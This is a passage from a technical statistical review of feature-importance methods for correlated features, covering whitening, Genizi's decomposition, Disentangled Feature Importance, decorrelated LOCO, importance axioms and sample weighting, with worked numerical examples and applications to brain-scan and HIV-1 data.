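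Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025) found in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* that decorrelating features one after another before applying the lasso can make the selection depend on their order. In an example with 100 cases, the outcome depended only on X1, and X2 was strongly correlated with X1. The lasso selected whichever of the two came first, so putting X2 first made it select a feature with no effect of its own.

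They therefore sort the features by predictive power before transforming them. They prove that, with enough data, the lasso then finds the right features if every relevant feature comes before the irrelevant features correlated with it. The order is easy to get right in the running example, where X1 is much more strongly correlated with Y than X2 is. In the twelve-feature simulation, X3 matters and X4 doesn't, but their correlations with the outcome are so close (0.80 and 0.78) that a modest sample could easily reverse their order.

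### Suppressor variables

Some researchers have hoped that whitening would also solve the problem of suppressor variables, which are features that are unrelated to the outcome but help prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by using age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

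*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest case. The outcome is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X1 is the outcome plus noise, and X2 is the noise alone. The model X1 − X2 always predicts the outcome correctly, but it needs X2 to cancel the noise in X1. If the noise has a variance of 4, the halved permutation scores are 5 for X1 and 4 for X2. Someone reading these scores would conclude that X2 is almost as closely related to the outcome as X1 is, although X2 is independent of the outcome.

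Haufe and colleagues argue that a positive score should imply an association with the outcome. They list permutation importance among the many methods that fail this requirement, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found the same failure in experiments. Conditional methods don't fix this, because X2 does add information about the outcome beyond X1. Refitting a linear model without X2 would raise its error from 0 to 0.8. X2's positive score is therefore a mistake only if the goal is to find features that are themselves associated with the outcome.

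A suppressor works only if it is correlated with the feature it corrects, so removing the correlation may also remove the unwanted credit.

### Whitening images before explaining them

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial images from the *XAI-TRIS* benchmark (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023). Each image is 8 by 8 pixels and shows a four-pixel T, a four-pixel L, or both, on a noisy background. The researchers know which pixels carry the signal, so they can check an explanation directly. They blurred the background to make neighbouring pixels correlated, which turns background pixels into suppressors for the shape's pixels.

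Clark and colleagues used four classification tasks, one linear and three non-linear. For each task, they trained a logistic regression, a fully connected neural network and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, and kept models that reached at least 80% accuracy. They applied 16 attribution methods, which assign a score to every pixel, with and without each of five transformations. They measured success by precision, the share of the signal pixels that appeared among the highest-scoring pixels, and by how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the true pattern.

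Correlated backgrounds made the explanations worse, and whitening partly corrected this. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and the correlation-based form helped most, bringing the average results close to those for uncorrelated backgrounds. Cholesky whitening and partial regression sometimes helped, but less than the other three. The benefit also varied considerably between attribution methods and models.

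The three successful transformations are nearly the same, so their agreement is unsurprising and less impressive than it sounds. Symmetric orthogonalisation differs from sphering only in using data that haven't been centred on zero, and Clark and colleagues centred the data first. Their implementation also rescales the features, which brings it close to the correlation-based form.

The results are also weak evidence about permutation importance, which was one of the 16 methods. Most of the others explain individual predictions, using the model's gradients, local approximations or Shapley values, and the main comparison averages over all 16.

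### Why partial regression won on paper and lost on images

Clark and colleagues also derived the weights of the best linear classifier after each transformation for a two-feature suppressor problem. X1 is again the outcome plus noise, and X2 is again pure noise, but the two noises are now correlated instead of identical. Only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero. The table gives the corresponding halved permutation scores for the best linear prediction of the outcome, when the noises have a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of one each.

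| Transformation | Score for X1 or its component | Score for X2 or its component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Sphering | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Correlation-based form | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Cholesky, X1 first | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Partial regression | 0.74 | 0 |

Partial regression succeeds because the residual of X1, X1 − 0.8·X2, is already the best linear classifier, so adding other features doesn't improve it. Cholesky whitening should also work if X2 comes first, since it then keeps X2 unchanged and turns X1 into the same residual. Clark and colleagues report a non-zero weight for X2 in that order too, but their formula appears to leave the class averages in the old order.

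They expect the success of partial regression not to carry over to more features, because each residual then mixes all the others. In the ideal linear case it does carry over. The coefficient of a feature's residual in the best linear model is

coefficient = covariance of the feature with the outcome / variance of the residual

and the covariance is zero for a suppressor, however many other features there are. The formula also explains the odd scores in the running example. X2 has a covariance of 4 with the outcome, so partial regression gives its residual a large coefficient, although the original model doesn't use X2 at all.

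The images are far from this ideal case. Three of the four tasks are non-linear, so a pixel's covariance with the outcome no longer determines its role. The blurred background also makes each pixel almost predictable from its neighbours. The residuals are then tiny differences between nearly equal numbers, and small errors in the estimated regressions can change them greatly. The residuals are also still correlated, so attribution methods that work poorly with correlated features continue to work poorly.

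Symmetric whitening, by contrast, never fully removes the suppressor, but it keeps each new pixel close to the original and reduces the importance wrongly assigned. A small positive score on a background pixel doesn't lower a measure like precision, which depends only on which pixels rank highest.

### Partial whitening of brain measurements

In April 2026, Petiton, Grigis and colleagues applied whitening to real brain scan data in *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*. They trained logistic regressions to distinguish patients from healthy people, using 861 participants for bipolar disorder and 604 for schizophrenia. The 280 features were the volumes of grey matter and cerebrospinal fluid in 140 brain regions. Volumes in a region on the left side of the brain are strongly correlated with those in its counterpart on the right, and a region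 with more grey matter tends to have less fluid.

Instead of whitening all 280 features together, Petiton and colleagues whitened these known pairs, using the correlation-based form. They whitened the grey matter and fluid pairs fully but the left and right pairs only partly, because the link between the two sides may itself differ between patients and healthy people. Partial whitening uses the weights

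α·W + (1 − α)·I

where I leaves the features unchanged and α is between 0 and 1. They set α to 0.3, which is a mild correction. For a pair with a correlation of 0.8, it would lower the correlation only to about 0.61.

Whitening did not significantly change accuracy. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, went from 76.4% to 76.2% for bipolar disorder and from 81.7% to 81.0% for schizophrenia. Petiton and colleagues then converted the model's weights back to the original features and compared the rankings with those from large meta-analyses by the ENIGMA consortium. Agreement improved for bipolar disorder. Some expected regions, such as the hippocampus, moved up the ranking for schizophrenia, but the overall correlation with the published rankings remained insignificant. They attribute this to the use of different brain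 maps.

These importances are regression weights, not permutation scores, and whitening changed them because the model penalised large weights. Without that penalty, converting the weights back to the original features would give exactly the weights of a logistic regression trained without whitening. On the original features, the penalty favours similar weights for the left and right sides. Whitening enlarges the difference between the two sides, so the model can use that difference at a lower penalty. This fits the schizophrenia results, in which the pallidum and the putamen (two structures deep in the brain) were in the top seven on both sides without whitening, but only on the right side with it.

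The improved agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that whitening recovered the true importance of each region. Analysts have some freedom in choosing the pairs and α, and the published rankings describe how single regions differ between patients and healthy people rather than each region's role in a joint prediction.

### Where whitening falls short

Whitening removes only linear dependence. A zero-mean Gaussian feature and its square, for example, are dependent but already uncorrelated, so whitening only rescales them and the importance scores have the same problems as before. Non-linear transformations can handle such cases, but the resulting components are harder to describe.

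A component's meaning can be unclear even when the transformation is linear. With floor area and number of rooms, the first principal component is overall size and the second is something like how large the rooms are. A buyer would recognise both, but with fifty features, most components are mixtures that nobody has a name for. Principal components can also be arbitrary. In the twelve-feature simulation, X5 to X12 are independent and have equal variances, so the variance is the same in every direction among them. How the components mix these features then depends on chance differences in the sample, and the features' 54 units of signal are divided differently among the components in every sample. Symmetric whitening avoids this because it leaves features that are already uncorrelated almost unchanged.

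The covariance matrix is another weak point. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a variance of 0.02, and whitening multiplies that difference by about seven. The difference may be just rounding or measurement error, but it becomes a component as large as any other. If the features are exact copies, their difference has zero variance and the calculation fails. It also fails when there are more features than cases. In that case, Zuber and Strimmer use shrinkage estimates, which pull the correlations towards zero but leave the components partly correlated. If shrinkage turned a correlation of 0.8 into 0.6, the supposedly uncorrelated components would still have a correlation of about 0.38.

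Finally, the scores describe a model trained on the components, which may not be the model the analyst wanted to explain. Linear regression without a penalty gives the same predictions either way, but trees can give different ones. If the outcome jumps when X1 passes zero, a tree trained on the original features needs only one split, while a tree trained on the sum and difference of X1 and X2 has to approximate a diagonal boundary with many small steps.

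Decorrelating the internal features of a neural network also changes the network being explained, even when accuracy doesn't fall. *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this in an image classifier. A standard whitening layer alone reduced test accuracy from 94.6% to 81.4%, while the paper's own method, which combined whitening with other training goals, reached 95.1%.

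A model trained on uncorrelated components gives importance scores for the components rather than the original features. Carignan and Egurtzegi (2021), in *Principal components variable importance reconstruction (PC-VIR)*, therefore add a step that reconstructs the importance of the original acoustic measurements from the principal components of speech data.

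## Carrying importance from independent components back to the original features

A model trained on uncorrelated components gives importance scores for those components, but an analyst usually wants scores for the original features, such as floor area and number of rooms. Some methods add a final step that converts the component scores into feature scores. Statisticians developed this step for linear regression in the 1990s, and Du and colleagues have extended it to other models. In the running example, this step gives X1 a score of 17 and X2 a score of 8, although the outcome doesn't depend on X2 once X1 is known.

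### Genizi's decomposition

Genizi (1993), in *Decomposition of R2 in Multiple Regression with Correlated Regressors*, divides the variance that a linear regression explains among correlated features. The method can start from symmetric whitening in its correlation-based form, which turns X1 and X2 into components Z1 and Z2 with scores of 20 and 5. Reversing the transformation gives

X1 = 0.894·Z1 + 0.447·Z2 and X2 = 0.447·Z1 + 0.894·Z2

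These coefficients are the entries of the square root of the correlation matrix, the matrix that gives the correlation matrix when multiplied by itself. Each is also the correlation between a feature and a component. Their squares are 0.8 and 0.2, so Z1 accounts for 80% of X1's variance and Z2 for the other 20%. The squares serve as weights:

score of X1 = 0.8·20 + 0.2·5 = 17

score of X2 = 0.2·20 + 0.8·5 = 8

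Each component's weights also add up to one, so its entire score is divided among the features and the total stays at 25. If the features form blocks that are uncorrelated with each other, the scores in each block add up to what that block explains. Genizi calls the scores descriptive and supplements them with a measure of how far the features are from being uncorrelated, which helps to assess how approximate the decomposition is.

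The scores of 17 and 8 can also be explained more simply. Only X1 can supply 9 of the 25 units of signal, and either feature can supply the other 16. Splitting those 16 equally gives X1 a score of 9 + 8 = 17 and the other feature a score of 8. These are the Shapley values calculated earlier, and the two methods always agree when there are only two features.

With more features they can differ. In 2000, J. W. Johnson proposed "relative weights", which Chang and Chen note are the same as Genizi's measure. Johnson compared them with general dominance, which averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features, as Shapley values do. In 28 of 31 data sets, relative weights came closer to general dominance than an older way of passing the scores back did. They also take far less computation than general dominance when there are many features.

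Zuber and Strimmer discuss another way to divide the explained variance, the Hoffman-Pratt product measure, which multiplies a feature's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. In the units of the running example, it gives 25 to X1 and 0 to X2. But a feature's score can be negative. If the model were 6·X1 − X2, X2 would score −3.8, compared with 7.4 under Genizi's method.

### From whitening to optimal transport

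Whitening makes features independent only if they are Gaussian. Du and colleagues replace it with optimal transport, a general method for turning one distribution into another. Their target is a distribution in which every coordinate is Gaussian and independent of the others. A transport plan specifies where each case moves, and the optimal plan has the smallest average squared distance between start and destination.

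For Gaussian features with variance one, the optimal transport plan is symmetric whitening. This fits the finding that symmetric whitening keeps the components as close as possible to the original features. For other features, the plan can be nonlinear, in which case no weighted sum of the features can reproduce it.

A plan that sends each case to a single destination doesn't always exist. For example, a yes-or-no feature has only two values, which can't cover the continuous range of a bell curve. Du and colleagues therefore use entropic optimal transport, which spreads each case over a range of destinations, with a setting called ε controlling how widely. For any ε above zero, there is exactly one optimal plan.

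### Disentangled Feature Importance

The resulting method, Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI), has five steps:

1. Train a model of the outcome on the original features, and find the transport plan from these features to independent Gaussian components.
2. Express the model in terms of the components. The prediction at a point z is the average of the model's predictions over the cases that the plan could have sent there. Call it η(z).
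3. Score each component by redrawing its value from a standard Gaussian and halving the rise in squared error. Because the components are independent, this needs no model of one component given the others.
4. Measure how much the expected value of each original feature changes when one component changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Square this slope.
5. For each original feature, multiply the variation in step 3 by the squared slope in step 4, average over the data, and add up the results over all components.

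As a formula, with Sₗ(z) for the expected value of feature l at the point z:

score of Xₗ = Σⱼ E[ Var(η(Z) | all components except Zⱼ) · (∂Sₗ/∂zⱼ)² ]

In the running example, the slopes are the constants 0.894 and 0.447, and the formula reduces to Genizi's. If the transport is non-linear, the slopes vary from point to point.

Here the outcome model is trained on the original features, which avoids one drawback of training on components. But when the plan spreads cases widely, step 2 averages predictions for different cases and loses some of the signal.

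### When the scores add up to the explained variance

The component scores add up to the variance of η only if η is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions of single components. An interaction between two components counts twice, because redrawing either one destroys it, and a product of three components counts three times. For example, if η = Z1·Z2, the variance is 1, but each component's score is 1, so the total is 2.

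Passing the scores back to the original features leaves the total unchanged if those features are Gaussian with variance one and the transport is symmetric whitening. Otherwise, it can change the total again.

A model that is additive in the features may not be additive in the components. For example, cos(X1) has no interactions between features, but if X1 is a mixture of Z1 and Z2, cos(X1) contains interactions between Z1 and Z2.

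### Four simulations

Du and colleagues simulated four outcomes, with 2,000 cases and 100 runs each. They fitted forests of 500 trees, set ε to 0.001, and compared DFI with LOCO, two LOCO variants designed to correct for correlation, and approximate Shapley values. In M1 to M3, the correlation ρ between dependent features was 0.2 or 0.8.

| Model | Outcome, without noise | Dependent features |
|---|---|---|
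| M1 | 5·X1 | X1 and X2 |
| M2 | 5·cos(X1) + 5·cos(X2) | X1 and X2 |
| M3 | 1.5·X1·X2 if X3 is positive, X4·X5 if it is negative | X1 and X2; X4 and X5 |
| M4 | 5·X1 | X2 = 3·X1² + noise |

In M1, the running example, every method identified X1 as the important feature when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the scores of LOCO and its normalised variant shrank, while DFI, Shapley values and decorrelated LOCO still gave X1 a score of at least 16. Only DFI and Shapley values gave X2 any importance. Their exact values are the same here, so M1 can't be used to show that either is better.

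In M2, only DFI's total stayed close to the variance of the signal, which Du and colleagues count in its favour. But that match is probably partly luck. At a correlation of 0.8, the signal's variance is 16.2, while the exact DFI scores add up to about 22.8 because of the interactions that the cosines create. Exact Shapley values always add up to the signal's variance, so the forests and the sampling must have lowered the Shapley estimates. They probably lowered the DFI estimates too, which would have brought the total down from about 22.8 towards 16.2.

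M3 consists entirely of interactions. At a correlation of 0.8, the exact DFI scores are 1.49 each for X1 and X2, 1.37 for X3, and 0.66 each for X4 and X5. (The paper's appendix gives 0.33 for the last two, which appears to be missing a factor of two.) The scores add up to 5.7, about twice the signal's variance of 2.7. The estimates had the right order but were somewhat too low, which Du and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning interactions with a forest. When they used the true regression function instead, the estimates matched the theory.

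M4 tests non-linear dependence, where the program doesn't do what the theory requires. According to the appendix, it calculates the components by whitening the features and multiplying the result by 2/(2 + ε), which is 0.9995 in these simulations. The step back to the features is also linear, so X1 and X2, which are uncorrelated in M4, stay as dependent as before. With the correct regression function, X2 would then score zero. Du and colleagues report a positive score for X2, which probably comes from forests that used X2 for some of their splits. They acknowledge that M4 doesn't meet the method's assumptions and describe the result as a linear approximation.

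### Confidence intervals and running time

Du and colleagues checked their 90% confidence intervals on X3 to X10 in M1, which are irrelevant and independent of everything else. With ε at 0.001, the intervals contained the true value of zero between 91% and 99% of the time, for samples of 100 to 750 cases and correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. LOCO's intervals contained it between 94% and 99% of the time. Both methods therefore achieved at least 90% coverage for these features, often with wider intervals than necessary. The check didn't include X1 and X2, the two features whose scores depend on the transport.

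DFI's intervals also fail when the score is near zero, for the same reason that other quadratic scores' intervals do, and Du and colleagues recommend widening them. For scores well above zero, the theory requires the errors in the outcome model and the transport plan to shrink fast enough as the data grow. For the outcome model, a standard sufficient condition is that the true function has more than half as many derivatives as there are features. That means more than five derivatives for ten features, and more than 416 for the 832 features in the HIV-1 analysis below. A function that depends on only a few features can be much easier to learn, but an analyst can't assume this.

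DFI ran much faster than decorrelated LOCO and the Shapley approximation. It needs only one outcome model and one transport plan, however many features there are.

### Does X2 deserve a score of 8?

X2 should score zero under Reyero Lobo and colleagues' axiom, because it adds nothing once X1 is known. DFI guarantees zero only for features that are both irrelevant given the others and independent of them, such as X3 to X10.

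Du and colleagues reply that the score describes the signal a feature carries, and that a high score doesn't mean a model needs the feature. They say DFI isn't meant for choosing a small set of features.

The twelve-feature simulation from *Conditional variable importance for random forests* shows how high a score passed back from the components can be for a feature that a model doesn't need. In this simulation, X1 to X4 have pairwise correlations of 0.9. *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (2026), which proposes a correction to the step that passes scores back, gives a formula for the weights when all correlations are equal. Applied to these four features, the formula gives 52% of each component's score to its own feature and 16% to each of the other three.

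| Feature | Coefficient | Component score | Score after passing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 5 | 41.0 | 36.3 |
| X3 | 2 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| X4 | 0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| X5, X6 | −5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

X4 has no effect of its own but ranks above X5, whose coefficient is −5. This ranking is defensible if the goal is to find where the signal appears, because X4 alone explains about 117 units of signal and X5 alone explains 25. It would badly mislead someone who hoped to change the outcome by changing X4.

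The reply works less well for suppressor variables. In the earlier example, X1 is the outcome plus noise with a variance of 4, and X2 is the noise alone. Genizi's method assigns 0.6 of the outcome's variance of 1 to X1 and 0.4 to X2. X2 is independent of the outcome, so it carries no signal by itself. It gets a score because it helps remove the noise from X1, so the score is closer to a measure of how much X2 is needed than of how much signal it carries.

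A feature and its square cause a similar problem. Suppose the outcome is 5·X1 plus noise, and X2 is the square of X1, rescaled to variance one. Squaring removes the sign of X1, so the best prediction from X2 alone is the same for every case. Du and colleagues work through this kind of example using X1 itself as the component. The average squared slope of X2 with respect to X1 is 2, so X1 scores 25 and X2 scores 50. The formula measures how sharply a feature changes with an important component, and a feature can change sharply without being able to predict the outcome.

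In the running example, X2 carries signal, so a positive score fits the stated aim. But the size of that score is set by convention. X2 alone explains 16 units, and it receives 8 because the method divides the shared part equally.

### Copies and the choice of transport

When two features are exact copies, Du and colleagues set one component equal to the shared feature and make the other pure noise. Both copies move one-for-one with the first component, so each receives the full signal. If X1 is recorded in both metres and feet and both columns are rescaled to variance one, each column scores 25 and the total is 50. They defend giving both columns full credit because each carries the whole signal, though a model needs only one.

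The default transport, which is the plan with the smallest squared distance, instead treats the two columns alike and spreads the signal over both components. Each component and each column then scores 12.5. With ten copies, each would score only 2.5. Verdinelli and Wasserman criticise this dilution in Shapley values.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that DFI is a family of target quantities, and that changing the transport cost, the target distribution or ε changes what the score means. The table shows how much these choices can matter in the running example. In every row, the components are independent, the predictions are the same, and the formula from step 5 carries the scores back to the original features.

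| Components | Component scores | Score of X1 | Score of X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening | 20 and 5 | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Cholesky, X1 first | 25 and 0 | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| Cholesky, X2 first | 16 and 9 | 13.5 | 16 | 29.5 |
| Principal components | 22.5 and 2.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 41 |

The Cholesky rows correspond to a transport cost that is much higher for moving one feature than the other. With X2 first, X2 ranks above X1, even though X1 is the only feature in the equation for Y. Principal components give the two features equal importance. Only the symmetric whitening row preserves the total, which is a good reason to prefer that method, but that preference doesn't follow from the data.

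### Resistance of HIV-1 to an antibody

Du and colleagues applied DFI to 611 samples of HIV-1, the main type of HIV, to find which properties of the virus help it resist an antibody called VRC01. The outcome was whether the antibody concentration needed to neutralise half of the virus exceeded the measurable range. The 832 features, many of them correlated, fell into 14 groups, and a group's score was the sum of its features' scores.

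After correction for multiple testing, 30 of the 832 original features were significant, as were 19 scores in the component space. Three groups stood out:

- sites that vary together with the place where VRC01 binds
- sites linked to the attachment of sugar molecules that affect VRC01
- the binding site itself

Four more groups had smaller but significant scores, including the binding site for CD4, the protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The geometry of the virus and the geographic origin of the samples mattered little.

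DFI also shows which components each group's score comes from. The first two groups' scores came mostly from their own components, while the VRC01 binding site shared importance with the CD4 site and with exposed parts of the surface. A single conditional score per group would not reveal this overlap.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* analysed the same data earlier with a different target quantity and also found the binding site and sugar-related features to be central. This agreement makes it more credible that these groups matter, but it can't confirm how DFI divides importance among them.

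According to the paper's appendix, the program uses scaled principal components instead of symmetric whitening when there are more features than cases. If the HIV-1 analysis followed this rule, its scores also need caution, because features in a correlated block can all receive high scores and the total can exceed the explained variance (last row of the table). The leading groups form such a block. The rankings changed little when Du and colleagues varied ε, but that doesn't test the choice of components. They list high-dimensional data as a limitation because both the transport plan and the slopes are hard to estimate with few cases per feature.

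### Learning a non-linear transport

*Flow-Disentangled Feature Importance* (Chen, Guo and Du) replaces the transport plan with flow matching, which trains a neural network to transform the data gradually into independent components. The network can learn non-linear dependence that whitening misses. The method also works with any differentiable loss, so it can be used for classification and isn't limited to squared error.

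In experiments on simulated and real data, DFI detected important features more often than methods that remove features or permute them conditionally. Part of this advantage may come from measuring a different quantity, since a feature like X2 counts as important under DFI but not under conditional methods.

FDFI's software guide, *Core Concepts*, recommends the linear transport for roughly Gaussian features, the entropic version for a mix of numerical and categorical features, and the flow for complex dependence when there are more than 500 cases. The program also checks whether the components are independent. It computes the distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are independent, for every pair of components and reports the median. A low median suggests that most pairs are close to independent, but it can miss a pair that isn't. With ten components there are 45 pairs,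 so a feature and its square could remain fully dependent without affecting the median much.

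## Scoring features as if they were independent

If the analyst transforms the features into independent components, the scores depend on the transformation chosen. Other methods keep the original features and estimate the score each would have if it were independent of the rest. In the running example, that score is 25 for X1 and 0 for X2, whatever their correlation. Marginal permutation gives the same scores for the correct model, but a fitted model may predict badly for combinations that would occur if the features were independent, such as the small flat with nine rooms. Decorrelated LOCO estimates the outcome for such combinations, local sample weighting gives more weight to the rare cases that resemble them, and importance from accumulated local effects uses only small changes to real cases.

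### Decorrelated LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, start by changing the distribution of the data. Let X be the feature of interest, Z all the other features, and μ the best possible prediction from both. They keep the relationship between the outcome and the features but replace the joint distribution p(x, z) with p(x)·p(z). X and Z are then independent, and each keeps its own distribution. Decorrelated LOCO is the LOCO score under this new distribution:

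μ₀(z) = ∫ μ(x, z) p(x) dx

decorrelated LOCO = ∫∫ (μ(x, z) − μ₀(z))² p(x) p(z) dx dz

Here μ₀ is the best prediction without X. For X1 in the running example, μ is 5·x1 and μ₀ is zero, so the score is the average of 25·x1², which is 25. For X2, μ doesn't change with x2, so μ₀ equals μ and the score is 0.

Borgonovo and colleagues state that, for a perfect model, the unhalved marginal permutation score is exactly twice decorrelated LOCO. This is true if the feature has no interactions or is independent of the others, but not in general. If the outcome is X1·X2 and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the halved permutation score of X1 is 1.64, while decorrelated LOCO is 1. The scores differ because permutation compares a random value of X1 with the original one, which still depends on X2, while decorrelated LOCO compares values that are all independent of X2.

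### Why sparse regions make it hard to estimate

The simplest estimate combines the X of every case with the Z of every other case and measures how much the model's predictions vary with X. This has the same extrapolation problem as shuffling. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore add a correction based on the model's errors for real cases. Its main term is

2 · [ p(X)·p(Z) / p(X, Z) ] · (μ − μ₀) · (Y − μ)

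The ratio in brackets is large for cases that are rare in the data but would be common if the features were independent. In the running example, it is about 0.4 when X1 and X2 are both 1, and about 33 when X1 is 1 and X2 is −1. A few unusual cases can therefore dominate the correction, and the analyst has to estimate the density p(X, Z) where data are scarcest. In their later paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correction impractical.

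A model with a simpler form can fill the gaps. If the outcome is β·X plus any function of Z, decorrelated LOCO is β² times the variance of X. The analyst can estimate β by regressing the part of Y that Z doesn't predict on the part of X that Z doesn't predict. In the running example, these parts are 3·W plus noise and 0.6·W, so β is 5 and the score is 25. With this model, correlation affects how precisely the score is estimated, but not the value being estimated. With 2,000 cases, the error in β typically shifts the score by about 0.4 at a correlation of 0.8 and by about 1.6 at 0.99. A more flexible version adds products of X with the other features.

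Verdinelli and Wasserman compared these estimates on 100 simulated data sets of 10,000 cases for each of four outcomes. The table gives the share of confidence intervals that contained the true value. "Additive" and "forest" refer to the models used for the unknown functions.

| Outcome, without noise | General estimate, additive | General estimate, forest | Model with products, additive | Model with products, forest |
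|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·X³ | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 2·X1·X2, scored as a pair | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| X²·(X + 1.4) + 2.8·Z² | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 2·X² + X·Z | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The model with products did best overall but failed badly in one combination. The general estimate was rarely adequate, even for the third outcome, where X and Z appear to be independent. Sparse regions can't explain the failure for that outcome, so the quantity seems hard to estimate for other reasons too.

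They also tried removing every feature whose correlation with X exceeds 0.5 and then computing ordinary LOCO, but the results were disappointing. In the running example, X2 would again score 16 instead of 0, as it does whenever the analyst removes X1 first.

### The axioms and the dispute over them

In 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed three axioms for importance measures:

- **Functional dependence.** A feature scores zero exactly when the best prediction μ doesn't change with it.
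- **Freedom from correlation.** The score can depend on the distribution of X and on the distribution of Z, but not on how X and Z depend on each other.
- **Linear agreement.** In a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient.

Decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three axioms once it is divided by the variance of X, but the division makes the score depend on the feature's units. Recording X1 in units that make its values ten times larger would reduce its coefficient from 5 to 0.5 and its score from 25 to 0.25, while the undivided score would stay at 25. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that the third axiom is debatable and say their main argument doesn't need it.

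They also want a measure that is easy to compute, has a bias that shrinks quickly as the models improve, and avoids large errors from regions with little data. Decorrelated LOCO falls short of these requirements, and they call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain". In a simulation with Y = 5·X1 plus noise and X2 = 3·X1² plus noise, their estimate of decorrelated LOCO was far too low because many combinations of X1 and X2 never occur.

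They eventually recommend normalised LOCO, which divides the ordinary LOCO score by the variance of X that the other features leave unexplained. In the running example, X1 scores 9/0.36 = 25 and X2 scores 0/0.36 = 0. The models only have to predict for real cases. But the division removes the effect of correlation completely only when the feature's effect is linear. If the outcome is X1² and the correlation is 0.8, normalised LOCO gives 3.28 instead of the 2 that X1 would score if it were independent. The division also magnifies errors. At a correlation of 0.99, the unexplained variance is 0.02, so an error of 0.1 in LOCO becomes an error of 5.

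Reyero Lobo and colleagues argued in 2025 that not every importance measure should have to be free from correlation, because whether to discount overlapping features, such as floor area and number of rooms, depends on the goal. Their own axiom allows either choice, since it only restricts scores of zero to features that add nothing beyond the others.

The two sides disagree less than their axioms suggest. When the noise is independent of the features, the functional dependence axiom and the axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues require a score of zero for the same features. Otherwise they can differ, for example when a feature affects the spread of the outcome but not its average. Both sides agree that X2 should score zero in the running example, so the dispute is about how large X1's score should be. Reyero Lobo and colleagues have the better argument, because the correlation axiom would rule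 out ordinary LOCO, which correctly measures the accuracy lost by dropping a feature.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* favours scores that depend only on a feature's own effect, but such scores can't always add up to the variance of the predictions. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1, and their correlation is −0.9. Each scores 1, for a total of 2, but the predictions have a variance of only 0.2 because the two effects mostly cancel.

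### Weighting the cases

Instead of predicting for missing combinations, an analyst can give more weight to the real cases that come closest to them. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, take the weights from causal inference. Researchers there often compare patients who did not receive their treatments at random, and they give more weight to a patient whose treatment was unlikely given the patient's other characteristics. Here the feature of interest plays the part of the treatment:

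weight of a case = p(xⱼ) / p(xⱼ | the other features)

This is the same ratio as in the correction for decorrelated LOCO. One of their examples has two yes-or-no features that usually agree.

| X1 | X2 | Share of cases | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

If the outcome equals X1, it averages 0.2 when X2 is 0 and 0.8 when X2 is 1, even though X2 has no effect on it. After weighting, both averages are 0.5. Weighting can also reveal an effect. If the outcome is 5·X1 − 3·X2, it averages 1 for both values of X2 before weighting. After weighting, it averages 2.5 when X2 is 0 and −0.5 when X2 is 1.

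Fröhlich and colleagues apply the weights during training, so that the model itself relies less on irrelevant features. They make only one feature at a time independent of the others, which is easier than making all the features independent at once. In a random forest, each split takes three steps:

1. For every candidate feature, estimate the weights from the cases that have reached this point in the tree. For a categorical feature, a logistic regression on the other features supplies the probabilities. For a continuous one, they use a linear regression with Gaussian residuals.
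2. Find the best split on each candidate using its own weights.
3. Choose the candidate whose split removes the largest share of the weighted variance. Shares allow a fair comparison because the total weighted variance differs between candidates.

Neural networks learn from small batches of cases. Before each batch, the method measures how strongly each feature affects the predictions and picks one feature at random, favouring those with stronger effects. It then draws the batch using that feature's weights.

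### The cost in effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data, because a few heavy cases determine most of the result. Fröhlich and colleagues measure the loss with Kish's formula:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the yes-or-no example, 100 weighted cases give about as much information as 64 unweighted ones. For two Gaussian features, 100 weighted cases are equivalent to about 88 unweighted ones at a correlation of 0.3 and about 71 at 0.4. At correlations of 0.5 or higher, the average squared weight is infinite, so the effective share of the data shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

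The weights therefore need some limit. Fröhlich and colleagues set a minimum effective share, cap the largest weights so that the sample reaches it, and spread the excess evenly over the other cases. A minimum of 1 makes all weights equal and corrects nothing. Lower values remove more of the dependence but can make the model predict less well. In the running example, where the correlation is 0.8, any fixed minimum leaves some dependence.

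### Experiments with weighted forests and networks

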